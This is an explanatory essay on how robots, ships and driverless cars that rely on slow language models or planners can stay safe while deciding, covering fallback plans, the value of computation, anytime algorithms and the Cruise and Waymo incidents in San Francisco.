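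AESOP's users have to provide recovery regions, whereas FORTRESS can find them in unfamiliar surroundings. It can also distinguish a ladder, which is safe to approach, from a person standing on one, who is not. However, a stored landing place may be out of date. A roof that was empty when the model identified it may have people on it ten seconds later, so the safety check after the alarm has to detect the change. On data from a walking robot, that check's accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe scenes, ranged from 66 to 90 per cent depending on which of three language-processing models it used.

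*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) adapts AESOP's approach to boats. Draft international rules require an autonomous ship to enter a predefined fallback state when it leaves the conditions it was designed for, and to let a person take control at any time. A remote operator can easily need more than 20 seconds to take over. After an alarm, the boat's software marks up to 15 short paths across open water on the camera image, and a model chooses either one of these paths or the option to hold position.

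Sinha and colleagues left open what should happen if the model doesn't answer in time. Christensen and colleagues chose a default for their boat, which holds its position if the model times out or gives an invalid answer. Holding position requires action, since the thrusters have to work against wind and current.

Researchers tested the system on 40 harbour scenes with fires, warning signs, divers' flags or people in the water, and asked at least 11 people to judge which actions were acceptable in each. The best model setting chose an acceptable action in 68 per cent of scenes, compared with 45 per cent for a boat that always holds its position. With so few scenes, the margins of error overlap. The model took about 16 seconds to respond, which mattered little because the boat started from rest and would move at only one knot. But the boat would follow a path chosen from the image at the time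 of the alarm, without replanning, so the method is less suitable if a swimmer or another vessel is moving.

*REINS* (2026) keeps the language model out of emergency decisions. When a car meets a situation that its rules don't cover, the software selects a verified fallback action in 2.6 milliseconds, and the car takes it. A language model then spends about 1.6 seconds proposing a new rule, which the car uses only in later encounters. The system is meant to run this way on a road, but in the experiments the simulation paused while the model worked, so they don't show how well the car copes during those 1.6 seconds.

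Other designs let the model advise a machine that is already moving. In *Slow Brain, Fast Planner* (2026), a fast planner steers a robot through city streets while a slower model takes one or two seconds to pick the best of the planner's proposed paths. If none of those paths is good, the model can't help. *TIC-VLA* (2026) trains a robot to act on reasoning that is up to ten seconds old, with the reasoning's age given as an input. The robot may learn to use late advice well, but training alone doesn't prove that it has an escape.

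### Where the guarantee can fail

AESOP's guarantee needs a known upper limit on the delay, and a limit that covers rare slow replies can force a machine to move much more slowly. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini took a median of 4.4 seconds to handle a command to a humanoid robot, but 13.0 seconds at the 95th percentile. In the example with 60 metres of clear road, a car would have to drive at 16 km/h instead of 38 to allow for the longer delay. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) warns that an attacker can also lengthen the delay.

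Designers can limit how long a machine waits for a decision by ignoring any answer that arrives late, as long as the machine has a fallback that doesn't need the answer. They should expect it to use that fallback often. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), a robot sends its decisions to a nearby computer and stops waiting after 0.3 seconds, which happens in 0.4 per cent of cases. At the median speed of 0.165 seconds per decision, a robot that was deciding continuously would fall back about once every 40 seconds. Its safety check takes 14 milliseconds and runs on the robot itself, so it still works if the connection is lost.

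The second assumption is that the machine correctly predicts what others could do. If a car had to allow for every physically possible movement, it could hardly use a two-lane road, since any oncoming driver might swerve across the centre line. Designers therefore usually assume that other people at least roughly obey traffic rules. The guarantee then holds only when nobody else breaks the assumed rules. The woman whom the Uber car killed in Tempe was crossing the road away from any pedestrian crossing, so a planner that assumed nobody would do this would have approved an escape that ran through her path.

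A machine also can't plan around something it can't detect. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) shows that standard safety methods, which may include a ready backup plan, can produce unsafe behaviour if the robot's internal model leaves out the hazard. AESOP therefore depends on its anomaly detector. In simulated driving scenes, its best text-based detector caught 95 per cent of anomalies when given accurate descriptions of the objects in view. With raw output from object-recognition software, its overall accuracy was only about 70 per cent, though the researchers attribute part of the drop to the artificial images.

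Small failures of these assumptions can combine. *When Delay Meets Drift* (2026) reports 4,000 pairs of simulated robot runs in which a delay was nearly harmless when the camera had its usual view but became a major cause of unsafe behaviour when the view shifted. The experiment covered only one robot-control model, but it suggests that engineers who test delay and unfamiliar surroundings separately may miss the worst cases.

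Finally, the recovery regions have to be safe. Under AESOP's theorem, a region counts as safe if the drone can stay there without breaking its programmed limits. A field would therefore count as safe even if children were playing in it, and so would hovering if the limits left out the battery. Someone has to check whether each region is actually safe and how long it will stay safe, just as someone should have asked how long the brakes on the train parked above Lac-Mégantic would hold with the engine off.

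### Machines that become too cautious to move

Critics of this approach point out that a machine can satisfy it by hardly moving. A car that allows for a child behind every parked van will crawl down a residential street, and a robot in a crowd may find no path that avoids every place people could step. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends that researchers report false alarms and completed tasks as well as accidents, because a system that often stops needlessly hasn't resolved the conflict between safety and usefulness.

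Better escapes remove some of the need for caution without weakening the safety guarantee. A Simplex system can use its complex controller only in states from which its backup controller can recover. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) describes a mobile robot that switches between several backup controllers according to the situation. Together they can recover from more states than any one of them can alone, so the robot can use its complex controller in more states.

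A harsher escape also gives a machine more options. At 60 km/h, a car needs 69 metres to stop if it brakes gently at 2 metres per second squared, but about 17 if it brakes at 8. If it keeps hard braking in reserve, it can drive faster past the parked van and will seldom have to brake that hard. When it does, the passengers get a jolt and the driver behind has less time to react.

False alarms do less harm if the first response is mild and reversible. In most of their tests, Sinha and colleagues set AESOP's detector to trigger on about 5 per cent of ordinary scenes. That rate would be intolerable if every alarm ended the flight, but AESOP only slows the drone until the model has analysed the scene. In a simulated flight without an alarm, the drone reached its goal with little interference from the escape plans.

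Assuming that others follow traffic rules gives a car still more freedom. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) uses this assumption for cars that can't see round obstacles. The car follows a "hopeful" plan, which may turn out well, only while it has an escape. That escape must work for every rule-abiding movement of the people and vehicles around the car, including any the car can't see. A child who runs out from behind a van may be breaking those rules, so the designer has to decide which violations are common enough for the escape to cover.

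*A Two-Stage Optimization-based Motion Planner for Safe Urban Driving* (2020) replaces the strict rule with a limit on the probability of a collision, and updates the plan often so that the car acts only on recent predictions. This lets the car merge into busy traffic where a strict planner might wait indefinitely. But the planner's designers accept that the car will occasionally have no escape, and they have to trust the software's estimate of how often this will happen.

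## The case for weighing each moment of thought

Designers who tell a machine to stop, carry on or take a prepared escape while it is still deciding choose its behaviour before they know what the decision will be about. Decision theorists doubt that any such rule can be best in every situation. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) contrasts a driver who must react quickly to avoid a sudden obstacle with a person choosing a retirement investment, who has time to reason slowly and carefully. On this view, thinking is an action like any other. It takes time and may lead to a better choice, so an agent should keep thinking only while the likely improvement outweighs the delay.

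The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1968 that a chess program could control its search this way. He had already distinguished Type I rationality, which means choosing the best action however much calculation that takes, from Type II, which also takes the burden of calculation into account. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later turned the idea into a working method and tested it on the board game Othello. They treat each step of a program's search as a decision in the same sense as an action in the world, according to the abstract of their 1989 paper, reproduced on the Chessprogramming Wiki. Researchers call reasoning about how to reason "metareasoning".

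### The value of a computation

The central quantity is the value of computation. In its simplest form it is

VOC(c) = E[U′] − U − C

where c is a possible piece of thinking, U is the expected value of the best action on present information, E[U′] is the average value of the action the agent would choose after doing c, and C is the cost of doing c, including the delay. If some piece of thinking has a positive value, the agent should do it. If none does, it should act.

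Russell and Wefald's full definition also accounts for later thinking. *Learning to select computations* (2017) states the gain as the improvement from doing a computation c and then continuing in the best possible way, minus a penalty for all the thinking involved.

Thinking therefore has no value if it can't change the choice, even if it would teach the agent something. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) illustrates this with a medical program. A 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing, and the program has to advise whether to put her on a ventilator. If her breathing is failing and nobody treats her, her heart may stop. But if doctors put her on a ventilator she doesn't need, they may struggle to wean her off it, and a long hospital stay could expose her to pneumonia.

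At a certain probability of respiratory failure, called p*, using a ventilator and not using one are equally good choices. Above p*, the program should recommend the ventilator. The program calculates the probability from a network of 37 linked medical variables, using a method that produces an upper and a lower limit and gradually brings them together. On a computer of the time, the gap halved about every 36 seconds. Once both limits are on the same side of p*, the program can make its recommendation and stop, even without the exact probability. In some of the sample cases, it could reach that point well before the calculation finished.

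Delay also changes the decision. The longer treatment takes to reach a patient in respiratory failure, the less it helps, until it is no better than no treatment. So p* changes while the program is calculating.

### Braking for something that may not be there

Take the car from the beginning, travelling at 50 km/h with a possible obstacle 35 metres ahead. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that the obstacle is real and a 98 per cent chance that it is a shadow. A needless stop costs 1, in whatever units, and a crash costs 1,000. A stop for a real obstacle costs nothing extra. The expected costs are

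- brake at once: 0.98 × 1 = 0.98
- drive on: 0.02 × 1,000 = 20

Braking is far better, even though it will almost always turn out to be unnecessary. With these values, the car's p* is 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1 per cent, and the car should brake whenever the chance of a real obstacle is higher than that.

The car's third option is to look again before deciding. Suppose a check takes half a second and always gives the right answer. The car would then brake only for real obstacles, which would remove the expected loss of 0.98. But it keeps moving during the check, and it can brake at no more than 8 metres per second squared.

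| Distance when the check begins | Distance when it ends | Braking then needed (m/s²) | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35.0 m | 28.1 m | 3.4 | +0.98 |
| 28.1 m | 21.1 m | 4.6 | +0.98 |
| 21.1 m | 14.2 m | 6.8 | +0.98 |
| 14.2 m | 7.2 m | 13.4 | −19.02 |

The check provides the same information in every row. In the first three, the car can still stop after the check finishes, so the delay does little more than require firmer braking. In the last row it can't, so waiting leads to a crash if the obstacle is real. The expected loss from the delay rises from 0 to 20, and the car should brake without checking. Uber's rule in Tempe made the car wait a second only in emergencies that already called for hard braking, when a check was most likely to do more harm than good.

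In practice the jump is less abrupt, because a car that brakes slightly too late still slows down before it hits the obstacle. But the jump is still steep, since this car hits the obstacle at about 17 km/h if it starts braking a tenth of a second after the last safe moment.

Real checks also make mistakes. Suppose this one recognises 95 per cent of real obstacles and correctly dismisses 90 per cent of shadows. If it reports a clear road, the chance of a real obstacle falls from 2 per cent to about 0.11 per cent. That is still just above the threshold for braking, so a single check can't change the decision. If a second check also reports a clear road, and the two make independent mistakes, the chance falls to about 0.006 per cent and the car can drive on. Waiting for two clear results before driving on reduces the expected loss from 0.98 to about 0.24. The two checks take one second in total,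 which the car can spare if it starts at 35 metres.

An agent that evaluated only one check at a time would miss this and brake. In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) found that agents using this one-step rule tend to stop thinking too early, because changing a decision often takes more than one computation. But they also prove that the rule never keeps an agent thinking when it should stop, since whenever the rule recommends more thinking, the best possible policy does too.

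They also prove a limit on how much thinking is worthwhile. If every computation lowers utility by the same amount, the best policy's average number of computations can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by that amount. Perfect information is worth 0.98 to the car, so if each check lowered utility by 0.1, the best policy would make fewer than ten checks on average.

A particular decision can still take much longer than the average. In one example, an agent chooses between an option that succeeds half the time and another that succeeds either one-third or two-thirds of the time. It can simulate the second option as often as it likes, for a small fixed fee each time. Another simulation is worth the fee as long as successes and failures stay nearly equal. They can stay that way for any length of time, although longer runs are exponentially less likely. A fixed fee also doesn't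 describe a car approaching an obstacle, for which the fourth half-second of deliberation is far more dangerous than the first three.

### Algorithms that always have an answer

An agent gains little from knowing when to stop thinking if it has no answer at that moment. Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, proposed a solution and gave it the name it still has. An anytime algorithm has three properties:

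- the computer can suspend and resume it at almost no cost;
- it returns some answer whenever the computer interrupts it;
- the answers improve in a predictable way as it gets more time.

Their example is a robot beside a conveyor belt. A partition hides part of the belt, and someone behind it puts objects on at irregular intervals. Once an object appears, the robot has to classify it and send it to the right bin before it reaches the end of the belt. The longer the robot studies an object, the more likely it is to classify it correctly, but a correct answer is useless after the object has passed.

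Dean and Boddy compare this with one-shot improvement, in which a procedure produces nothing useful until a fixed time has passed. If the deadline comes first, the robot falls back on a default reaction. The one-shot approach is adequate when the robot nearly always has about the same amount of time, but poor when the time varies. A language model that states its decision only at the end of its reasoning resembles the one-shot procedure. To serve as an anytime algorithm, it needs to reason in a different form. For example, it could state a provisional choice early and revise it.

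With several objects on the belt, the robot also has to divide its thinking time among them. Suppose one parcel will reach the end in two seconds and another in five. The last three seconds can only go to the second parcel, because the first will be gone. Dean and Boddy's method therefore works backwards, assigning those three seconds before it divides the earlier two. It gives each slice of those two seconds to the parcel whose classification would improve more. Since extra study brings diminishing returns and the second parcel already has three seconds, the first will often get most of the earlier time. Dean and Boddy prove that with small enough slices this schedule comes arbitrarily close to the best one, provided the responses to different objects don't depend on each other.

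*Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys the harder case of a system built from several anytime algorithms. A car, for example, might use one to recognise objects and another to plan around them. Extra time spent planning is wasted if the car has misidentified an obstacle, so the controller has to account for how errors in one stage affect the next.

More time doesn't always improve the answer. Dean and Boddy note that if a procedure relies on sensor readings from when it started, its answer may become less accurate as the world changes. Starting later gives it fresher readings but less time to use them. A procedure that has an answer at every moment may also give one that is unsafe to follow, such as a half-improved route that still passes through a wall.

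### When the clock runs during planning

Most planning programs work as if the world will not change until they finish. In situated temporal planning, time passes while the program searches, and a plan is useful only if there is still time to carry it out. Some plans expire before others, so the program has to choose which ones to work on.

*A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution* (Elboher, Bensoussan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a traveller who has to reach terminal C of an airport within 30 minutes. The traveller can take a train or a taxi but hasn't worked out the details of either.

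| | Train | Taxi |
|---|---|---|
| First steps | Leaves in 6 minutes, takes 22 | 2 minutes to call, 20 to drive |
| What is still unknown | 80%: arrives next to terminal C; 20%: needs a 10-minute bus | 50%: paying takes 1 minute; 50%: it takes 10 |
| Planning time needed to find out | 8 minutes | 50%: 4 minutes; 50%: 8 minutes |

Suppose first that the traveller must finish a plan before leaving. The train plan needs eight minutes of thought and the train leaves in six, so it can't work. The taxi takes at least 23 minutes including payment, so the traveller has to call within seven minutes. If the traveller divides the time equally, each plan has had only three and a half minutes of thought by then. The taxi plan needs at least four, so this approach always fails. The best choice is to think only about the taxi. That succeeds if planning takes four minutes and payment takes one, a chance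 of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Now suppose the traveller may set off before the plan is complete. The best policy is to think about the taxi for four minutes. If that produces a plan that will arrive on time, the traveller takes the taxi. Otherwise the traveller boards the train, which hasn't left yet, and uses the journey to work out the rest. The chance of success is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.85

Committing to the train immediately would give the traveller a chance of 0.8. Most of the improvement therefore comes from being able to act before planning ends, and thinking about the taxi for four minutes adds only 0.05. That thinking is still worthwhile because the traveller loses nothing by waiting until the train leaves in the sixth minute.

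With a deadline of 25 minutes instead of 30, the train arrives too late. The traveller can only make it by calling the taxi within two minutes, before any plan can be complete. Calling at once and working out the payment on the way succeeds half the time.

Setting off early rules out other plans. Someone on the train can't go back for the taxi and still arrive on time. Elboher and colleagues prove that if the latest starting time for each plan's remaining steps is known, there is always a best policy that postpones each action for as long as it can without making the plan late. Acting early is therefore useful only when waiting would rule out an option, which is why the traveller doesn't board before minute four.

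Finding the best policy is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly, so Elboher and colleagues tested several approximate methods on the 15-puzzle, a game of sliding numbered tiles into order. They used statistics from 10,000 solved puzzles to estimate how long planning would take and how many moves would remain. When each move took one unit of time, most methods usually succeeded. When moves took two or three units, methods that had to finish planning before moving succeeded much less often, while those that could move during planning did better.

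### Acting before the plan is complete

The traveller has a table of probabilities, but a planner working on a real task doesn't. The planner that Coles, Karpas and colleagues built in *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks* (2024) has to estimate the probabilities as it searches. They describe a truck backing towards a car, which means the car should move out of the way now and plan the rest of its journey later. A robot cooking dinner might likewise put a large pot of water on to boil before it has settled the recipe, because the water takes a long time to boil and almost any recipe will need it.

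Their planner explores possible sequences of actions as branches of a tree. From time to time it estimates its chance of finding a workable plan in two ways:

1. It assumes that it waits, keeps every branch open and continues to search.
2. For each possible first action, it assumes that it starts that action now and searches only the branches that begin with it.

The planner starts an action only if doing so raises the estimated chance of success by more than a set threshold. An earlier version of the theory relied on overoptimistic estimates, and a mistaken action can be impossible to reverse, so the researchers added two precautions. The planner can't start an action until it has explored at least ten points beyond it. If an action looks promising but the planner has explored too little of what follows, it concentrates its search there before deciding, because computation is valuable when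 it might change the decision.

The researchers tested the planner on logistics tasks from a robot competition, with teams of one, two and three robots. They simulated slow and fast computers by changing how many points the planner could explore per second. On slow computers, it solved many more problems than an otherwise identical planner that had to finish planning before acting. The advantage shrank on faster computers, and on fast enough ones the other planner could do better, because it never committed to a poor opening move. A spacecraft's processor is typically at least ten times slower than a computer on Earth, so Coles and colleagues suggest robotic space exploration as one use.

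The precautions mattered, because on faster computers the planner did worse than the one that waited when the researchers let it act after exploring a single point. On a second set of tasks, office deliveries by a small robot, nearly every version solved nearly every problem, so acting early made no visible difference. The tests also took place in a predictable world where actions never failed or overran. A real robot would need a way to recover if the action it started early went wrong.

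The planner could reduce that risk with the safe-state search from the previous section. It would then start an action early only if it also knew a way back from where the action would lead.

### Training a model to judge when to stop

A designer can also let a model learn the trade-off from experience. Schneider and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, in games that kept running while it reasoned. Nobody gave it a formula for the value of computation. It earned reward for succeeding in the game, and if it thought for too long it lost the reward. Their training has three parts:

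- **Real-time practice.** The model trains in a running game, where it can miss a turn by thinking too long.
- **New observations during reasoning.** The model receives each new state of the game as it occurs, as described earlier.
- **Gradually increasing time pressure.** The game at first advances every 1,600 tokens. The interval shrinks in stages, over 640 training steps, until it reaches the final speed.

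The researchers used *Snake* and *Frogger*, in which a frog crosses lanes of moving cars. Each game had three tasks for training and a fourth used only for testing. In *Frogger*'s fourth task, the frog had to cross the road and then return to its starting square.

The table shows what each part added in *Snake*, starting from a model trained in a game that waits for it to move. The best possible score is 1, and fewer tokens between game updates mean greater time pressure.

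| Training | Familiar tasks: 200 tokens | 100 tokens | 50 tokens | New task: 200 tokens | 100 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the model | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Adding real-time practice | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Adding new observations | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Adding gradual time pressure | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

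Real-time practice helped most, raising the average score by 48 points out of 100. Gradual time pressure raised scores substantially at the faster speeds on familiar tasks, but by only three points on the new task with 50 tokens between updates, which is one second at the illustrative rate of 50 tokens a second used earlier.

Schneider and colleagues also compared the finished model with others in both games. They trained one to think within a fixed budget so that it answered before each game update. Another used the two-model AgileThinker design, built on the model trained in a game that waits. The next table shows how much reward each lost when the interval between updates fell from 400 tokens to 50.

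| Agent | Reward lost on familiar tasks | Reward lost on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in a game that waits | At least 97% | At least 97% |
| AgileThinker | 60% | 52% |
| Fixed thinking budget | 43% | 54% |
| All three training techniques | 18% | 31% |

The failures in *Frogger*'s new task show why. At 50 tokens, the model trained in a waiting game never chose a bad move, but in every game a car hit the frog while the model was thinking. The model with a fixed budget always moved in time, but it lost 76 per cent of its games through bad moves and won only 24 per cent. The model with all three techniques won 69 per cent of its games, lost 19 per cent by acting too late and lost 12 per cent through bad moves.

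These results support the view that an agent should vary how long it thinks, though they don't isolate the effect of that ability. The model with the fixed budget also lacked the gradual training and the observations that arrived during reasoning, and either could account for part of the gap. When the game was slow, with 400 tokens per update, the fixed-budget model did slightly better on the new *Frogger* task, winning 97 per cent of games compared with 95 per cent for the other model.

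The experiments covered one small model and two simple games with few possible moves. Designers can slow down a game for training, but not real traffic, so a robot would probably need to learn in simulation first. A good average also doesn't guarantee that a model will act in time in every case. Waiting too long in 19 per cent of games is an impressive result in *Frogger*, but that rate would be unacceptable in a car.

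### The cost of deciding how long to think

Weighing a computation is itself a computation, so an agent could ask whether the weighing is worthwhile, then whether that question is worthwhile, and so on without end. Even one round takes time, and Horvitz and colleagues acknowledge that the overhead can be significant. They suggest doing the analysis in advance, when no patient is waiting, and storing simple rules for the program to apply later.

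Similarly, Schneider and colleagues' model learns over many training games when further thought tends to help, and it doesn't have to calculate anything extra during play. Dean and Boddy left scheduling time out of their analysis, arguing that their methods are simple enough to make it negligible when there are only a few events to consider.

In the 15-puzzle experiments, only one of the three methods with the highest average success ran in under a second, which Elboher and colleagues considered the longest the calculation could take if a planner had to repeat it often. Under a simpler rule, the planner chose what to think about as if no action were possible yet, and acted only when the chosen line of thought would otherwise expire. This rule succeeded slightly less often but ran orders of magnitude faster.

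A rule that takes little compute is enough when an agent has seconds or minutes to decide, but it may still be too slow for a car that has 200 milliseconds to switch to its backup.

### Probabilities that nobody knows

The braking example assumed a 2 per cent chance of a real obstacle, but a car cannot reliably estimate that probability for a shape it has never encountered. Some conclusions hold even if the estimate is far off. Braking is better than ignoring the shape at any probability above 0.1 per cent, so the estimate could be nearly 20 times too high without changing that choice.

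The case for a second check is more fragile because it depends on the two checks making independent mistakes. Two checks that use the same camera may both miss a grey object against a grey road. If they always failed together, the second would add no information and the chance of a real obstacle would stay at 0.11 per cent. The car should then brake, but an agent that wrongly assumed the checks were independent would drive on.

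Agents can learn some of the numbers they need. Horvitz and colleagues measured how quickly their medical program's limits converged on sample problems and used the result to predict the value of further calculation. Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein object that such methods require a lot of advance work, which makes them less practical and less accurate. Their own method needs no preparation. It uses an algorithm's progress on the current problem to predict how much its answer is likely to improve.

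That helps the agent estimate the expected gain, which is half of the formula. The agent can't tell from an algorithm's progress how far away an obstacle is or how soon a price will change, so it has to estimate the loss from delay using other evidence. Coles and colleagues had only rough estimates of both the gain and the loss, but their planner still did better under tight deadlines. Their threshold for acting early compensated for some of the error in these estimates, but they chose its value by experiment, and there is no reason to expect the same value to suit another task.

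### Small errors near the deadline

At 50 km/h, the car can safely wait until about 1.65 seconds after it first detects the shape to start braking, if it can brake at 8 metres per second squared. On a wet road that allows only 5, it can wait only about 1.13 seconds. If the car assumed the wet road was dry, it would still run a third check, which would end at 1.5 seconds. It would then brake as hard as it could and, if the obstacle was real, hit it at about 26 km/h.

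Braking too early loses far less than braking too late. If the car brakes half a second earlier than necessary, it loses at most 0.98, the value of one check, but it loses 1,000 if it brakes too late and the obstacle is real. An agent that acted at its best estimate of the last safe moment would be late about half the time.

Supporters of weighing reply that the agent should include its uncertainty about the deadline in the sum. If q is the chance that a check will make braking too late, a perfect check is worthwhile only when

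0.02 × q × 1,000 < 0.98

which means that q must be below 4.9 per cent. A car that thought there was a 5 per cent chance of a wet road should therefore brake before the third check, even though the road is probably dry. The formula produces a safety margin without anyone having to add one.

However, the margin depends on the costs someone has chosen. With q just below 4.9 per cent, the car would crash in about one of every 1,000 alarms in return for avoiding a needless stop in nearly all the others. Most people would reject that trade, which suggests that a cost of 1,000 is too low. With a cost of 1,000,000, q would have to be below 0.005 per cent and the car would brake for almost any shadow. The designer can't calculate the right cost from sensor data, because it depends on how many needless stops would be as bad as one crash.

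A designer who doesn't trust the calculation near the deadline can combine it with the braking rule from the previous section, using a cautious assumption about the road. Until that rule makes the car brake, the car can weigh whether another check is worth the delay. In the example, a car that assumed a wet road would have time for two half-second checks. It would have to skip the third, which would be worth the delay only on a dry road.

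## Whether stopping is safe: the record of driverless cars

Nearly every design described so far has the system stop if nothing better is available. Driverless taxis now do this on public streets, and two cases in San Francisco are unusually well documented. In one, a car stopped after hitting a pedestrian, then moved again to find a better place to stop. In the other, cars across the city waited at junctions for a person to tell them they could go.

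### A car that stopped and then moved

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, pulled away from a traffic light in San Francisco alongside a Nissan with a human driver. A woman was crossing the road ahead against the pedestrian signal. She had passed through the Cruise car's lane when oncoming traffic blocked her way, and she paused in front of the Nissan. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled.

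Cruise (2024) published the investigation it had commissioned, including a partly redacted analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the investigation's separate timelines. The table draws on both.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman; the Cruise car is travelling at 28 km/h in the next lane |
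| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, when the car is about 6.6 metres from the point where it will hit her; this is the last moment at which braking could avoid her |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer, at 31 km/h |
| 0 | It hits her at 30 km/h, and its front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off to pull over, dragging her at up to 12 km/h |
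| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car and see it already pulling over |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest, about 6 metres beyond its first stop |

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. But an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and found out what had happened before driving on.

The Cruise software's response to a collision depended partly on where on the car the impact occurred. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop here, but the software recorded a side impact, which it treated as less severe, and started an "outermost lane stop", a manoeuvre meant to take the car out of active traffic. The software located an impact by looking up where it had last tracked the object. The car's body hid most of the woman from its lidar, which measures distance with laser light.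 Only her raised leg was in view, bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car.

The car was already in the outermost lane, so even the wrong manoeuvre should have left it where it was. But a second mistake, a mislabelled lane edge in Cruise's digital map, led the software to calculate that the car still had to move.

Better recognition of pedestrians might not have prevented the dragging. After a collision, the software treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a possible pedestrian, so Exponent ruled out the car's failure to classify the woman as a cause of the pullover. The software needed her location. Pulling over always requires more information about the surroundings than staying still, and the collision had just made the car's information less reliable.

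Koopman argues that a car should wait briefly for remote staff after any collision it detects. The Cruise car waited a twentieth of a second, but the staff needed up to five seconds to connect. He suggests that Cruise's designers may have wanted the car to clear the road quickly because earlier robotaxis had drawn heavy criticism for blocking traffic. If so, complaints about stopped cars contributed to a design that made this car move when it should have stayed where it was.

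The *ODI Resume* (2025) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, records that Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars and stated that, with the update, the car would have remained stationary. The crash is therefore poor evidence against stopping, and much better evidence against a fallback that moves a car after a collision before anyone has checked what is underneath it.

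### Seven thousand dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Cars run by Waymo, a division of Alphabet, treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to cross. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, that its cars wait until someone answers, however long that takes.

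Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, and for several hours they had little trouble. At about 5 p.m. the cars began sending requests for confirmation much faster than usual. Answers slowed, and some cars stayed at junctions on streets the outage had already clogged. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m.

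*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's records of how stopped Waymo cars affected emergency crews. One car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Firefighters at the burning substation had to move another to make room for more crews, and a third blocked a fire vehicle on its way to a different fire. Dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to be taken off the road, as he recounted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

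Waymo at first treated its count of stopped cars as confidential, then released it in January 2026. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, later summarised a public hearing that added more figures.

| Measure | Count | Limits of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo cars in the affected area, noon to 11 p.m. | 829 | Some were there only briefly |
| Stops of two minutes or longer | 1,593 | Includes stops caused by congestion and other drivers |
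| Stops that ended with the car driving on | Over 96% | Does not show how long they lasted |
| Cars that staff or emergency crews retrieved | At least 63 | Includes cars parked out of the way |
| Separate incidents reported to the city | 42, against 6 the previous Saturday | City staff were too busy to record many others |
| Emergency responses obstructed | 3 | Probably an undercount |

Waymo's figure counts stops, and one car could stop several times, so fewer robotaxis may have stalled than the more than 1,500 in SFCTA's summary. Each stop lasted at least two minutes, so the total was at least 53 hours and could be far higher. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

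Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". The cars behaved as Waymo had designed them to. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller outages.

### Why a harmless default can fail across a fleet

One car that waits 30 seconds for an answer causes little trouble. If hundreds of cars ask at once, each answer takes longer to arrive because the same people have to deal with all of them. When staff can't keep up, the average wait is roughly

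w = N/μ − D

where N is the number of cars, μ is the number of requests the staff can answer per minute and D is the number of minutes a car drives between requests. A negative result means that the staff can keep up.

Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, according to The Voice of San Francisco, but it declined to disclose how many support each car. Suppose 20 people support 800 cars and take 30 seconds over each request, so they can answer 40 a minute. On an ordinary day, each car asks for help once every 40 minutes of driving, so the fleet sends 20 requests a minute and nobody waits long. In a blackout, each car asks once every five minutes of driving, and requests initially arrive at 160 a minute. The queue grows until about 600 of the 800 cars are stopped and the average wait is 15 minutes. It levels off there only because stopped cars don't send new requests.

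Doubling the staff would reduce the wait to about five minutes. Cutting the cars' requests to a quarter would nearly eliminate it with no new staff. Waymo's main technical change follows the second approach. The company can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives its cars more context and reduces their requests for confirmation. It has also added an alarm that alerts staff when requests suddenly increase. Because the cars now cross more dark junctions without confirmation, the change is an improvement only if they handle those junctions well enough on their own.

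The formula does not account for the traffic jam itself. Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have to free particular cars in the right order. A system that handles each car's request separately may not find that order. Smith also notes that a power cut could disable the mobile network, and then no number of remote assistants would help.

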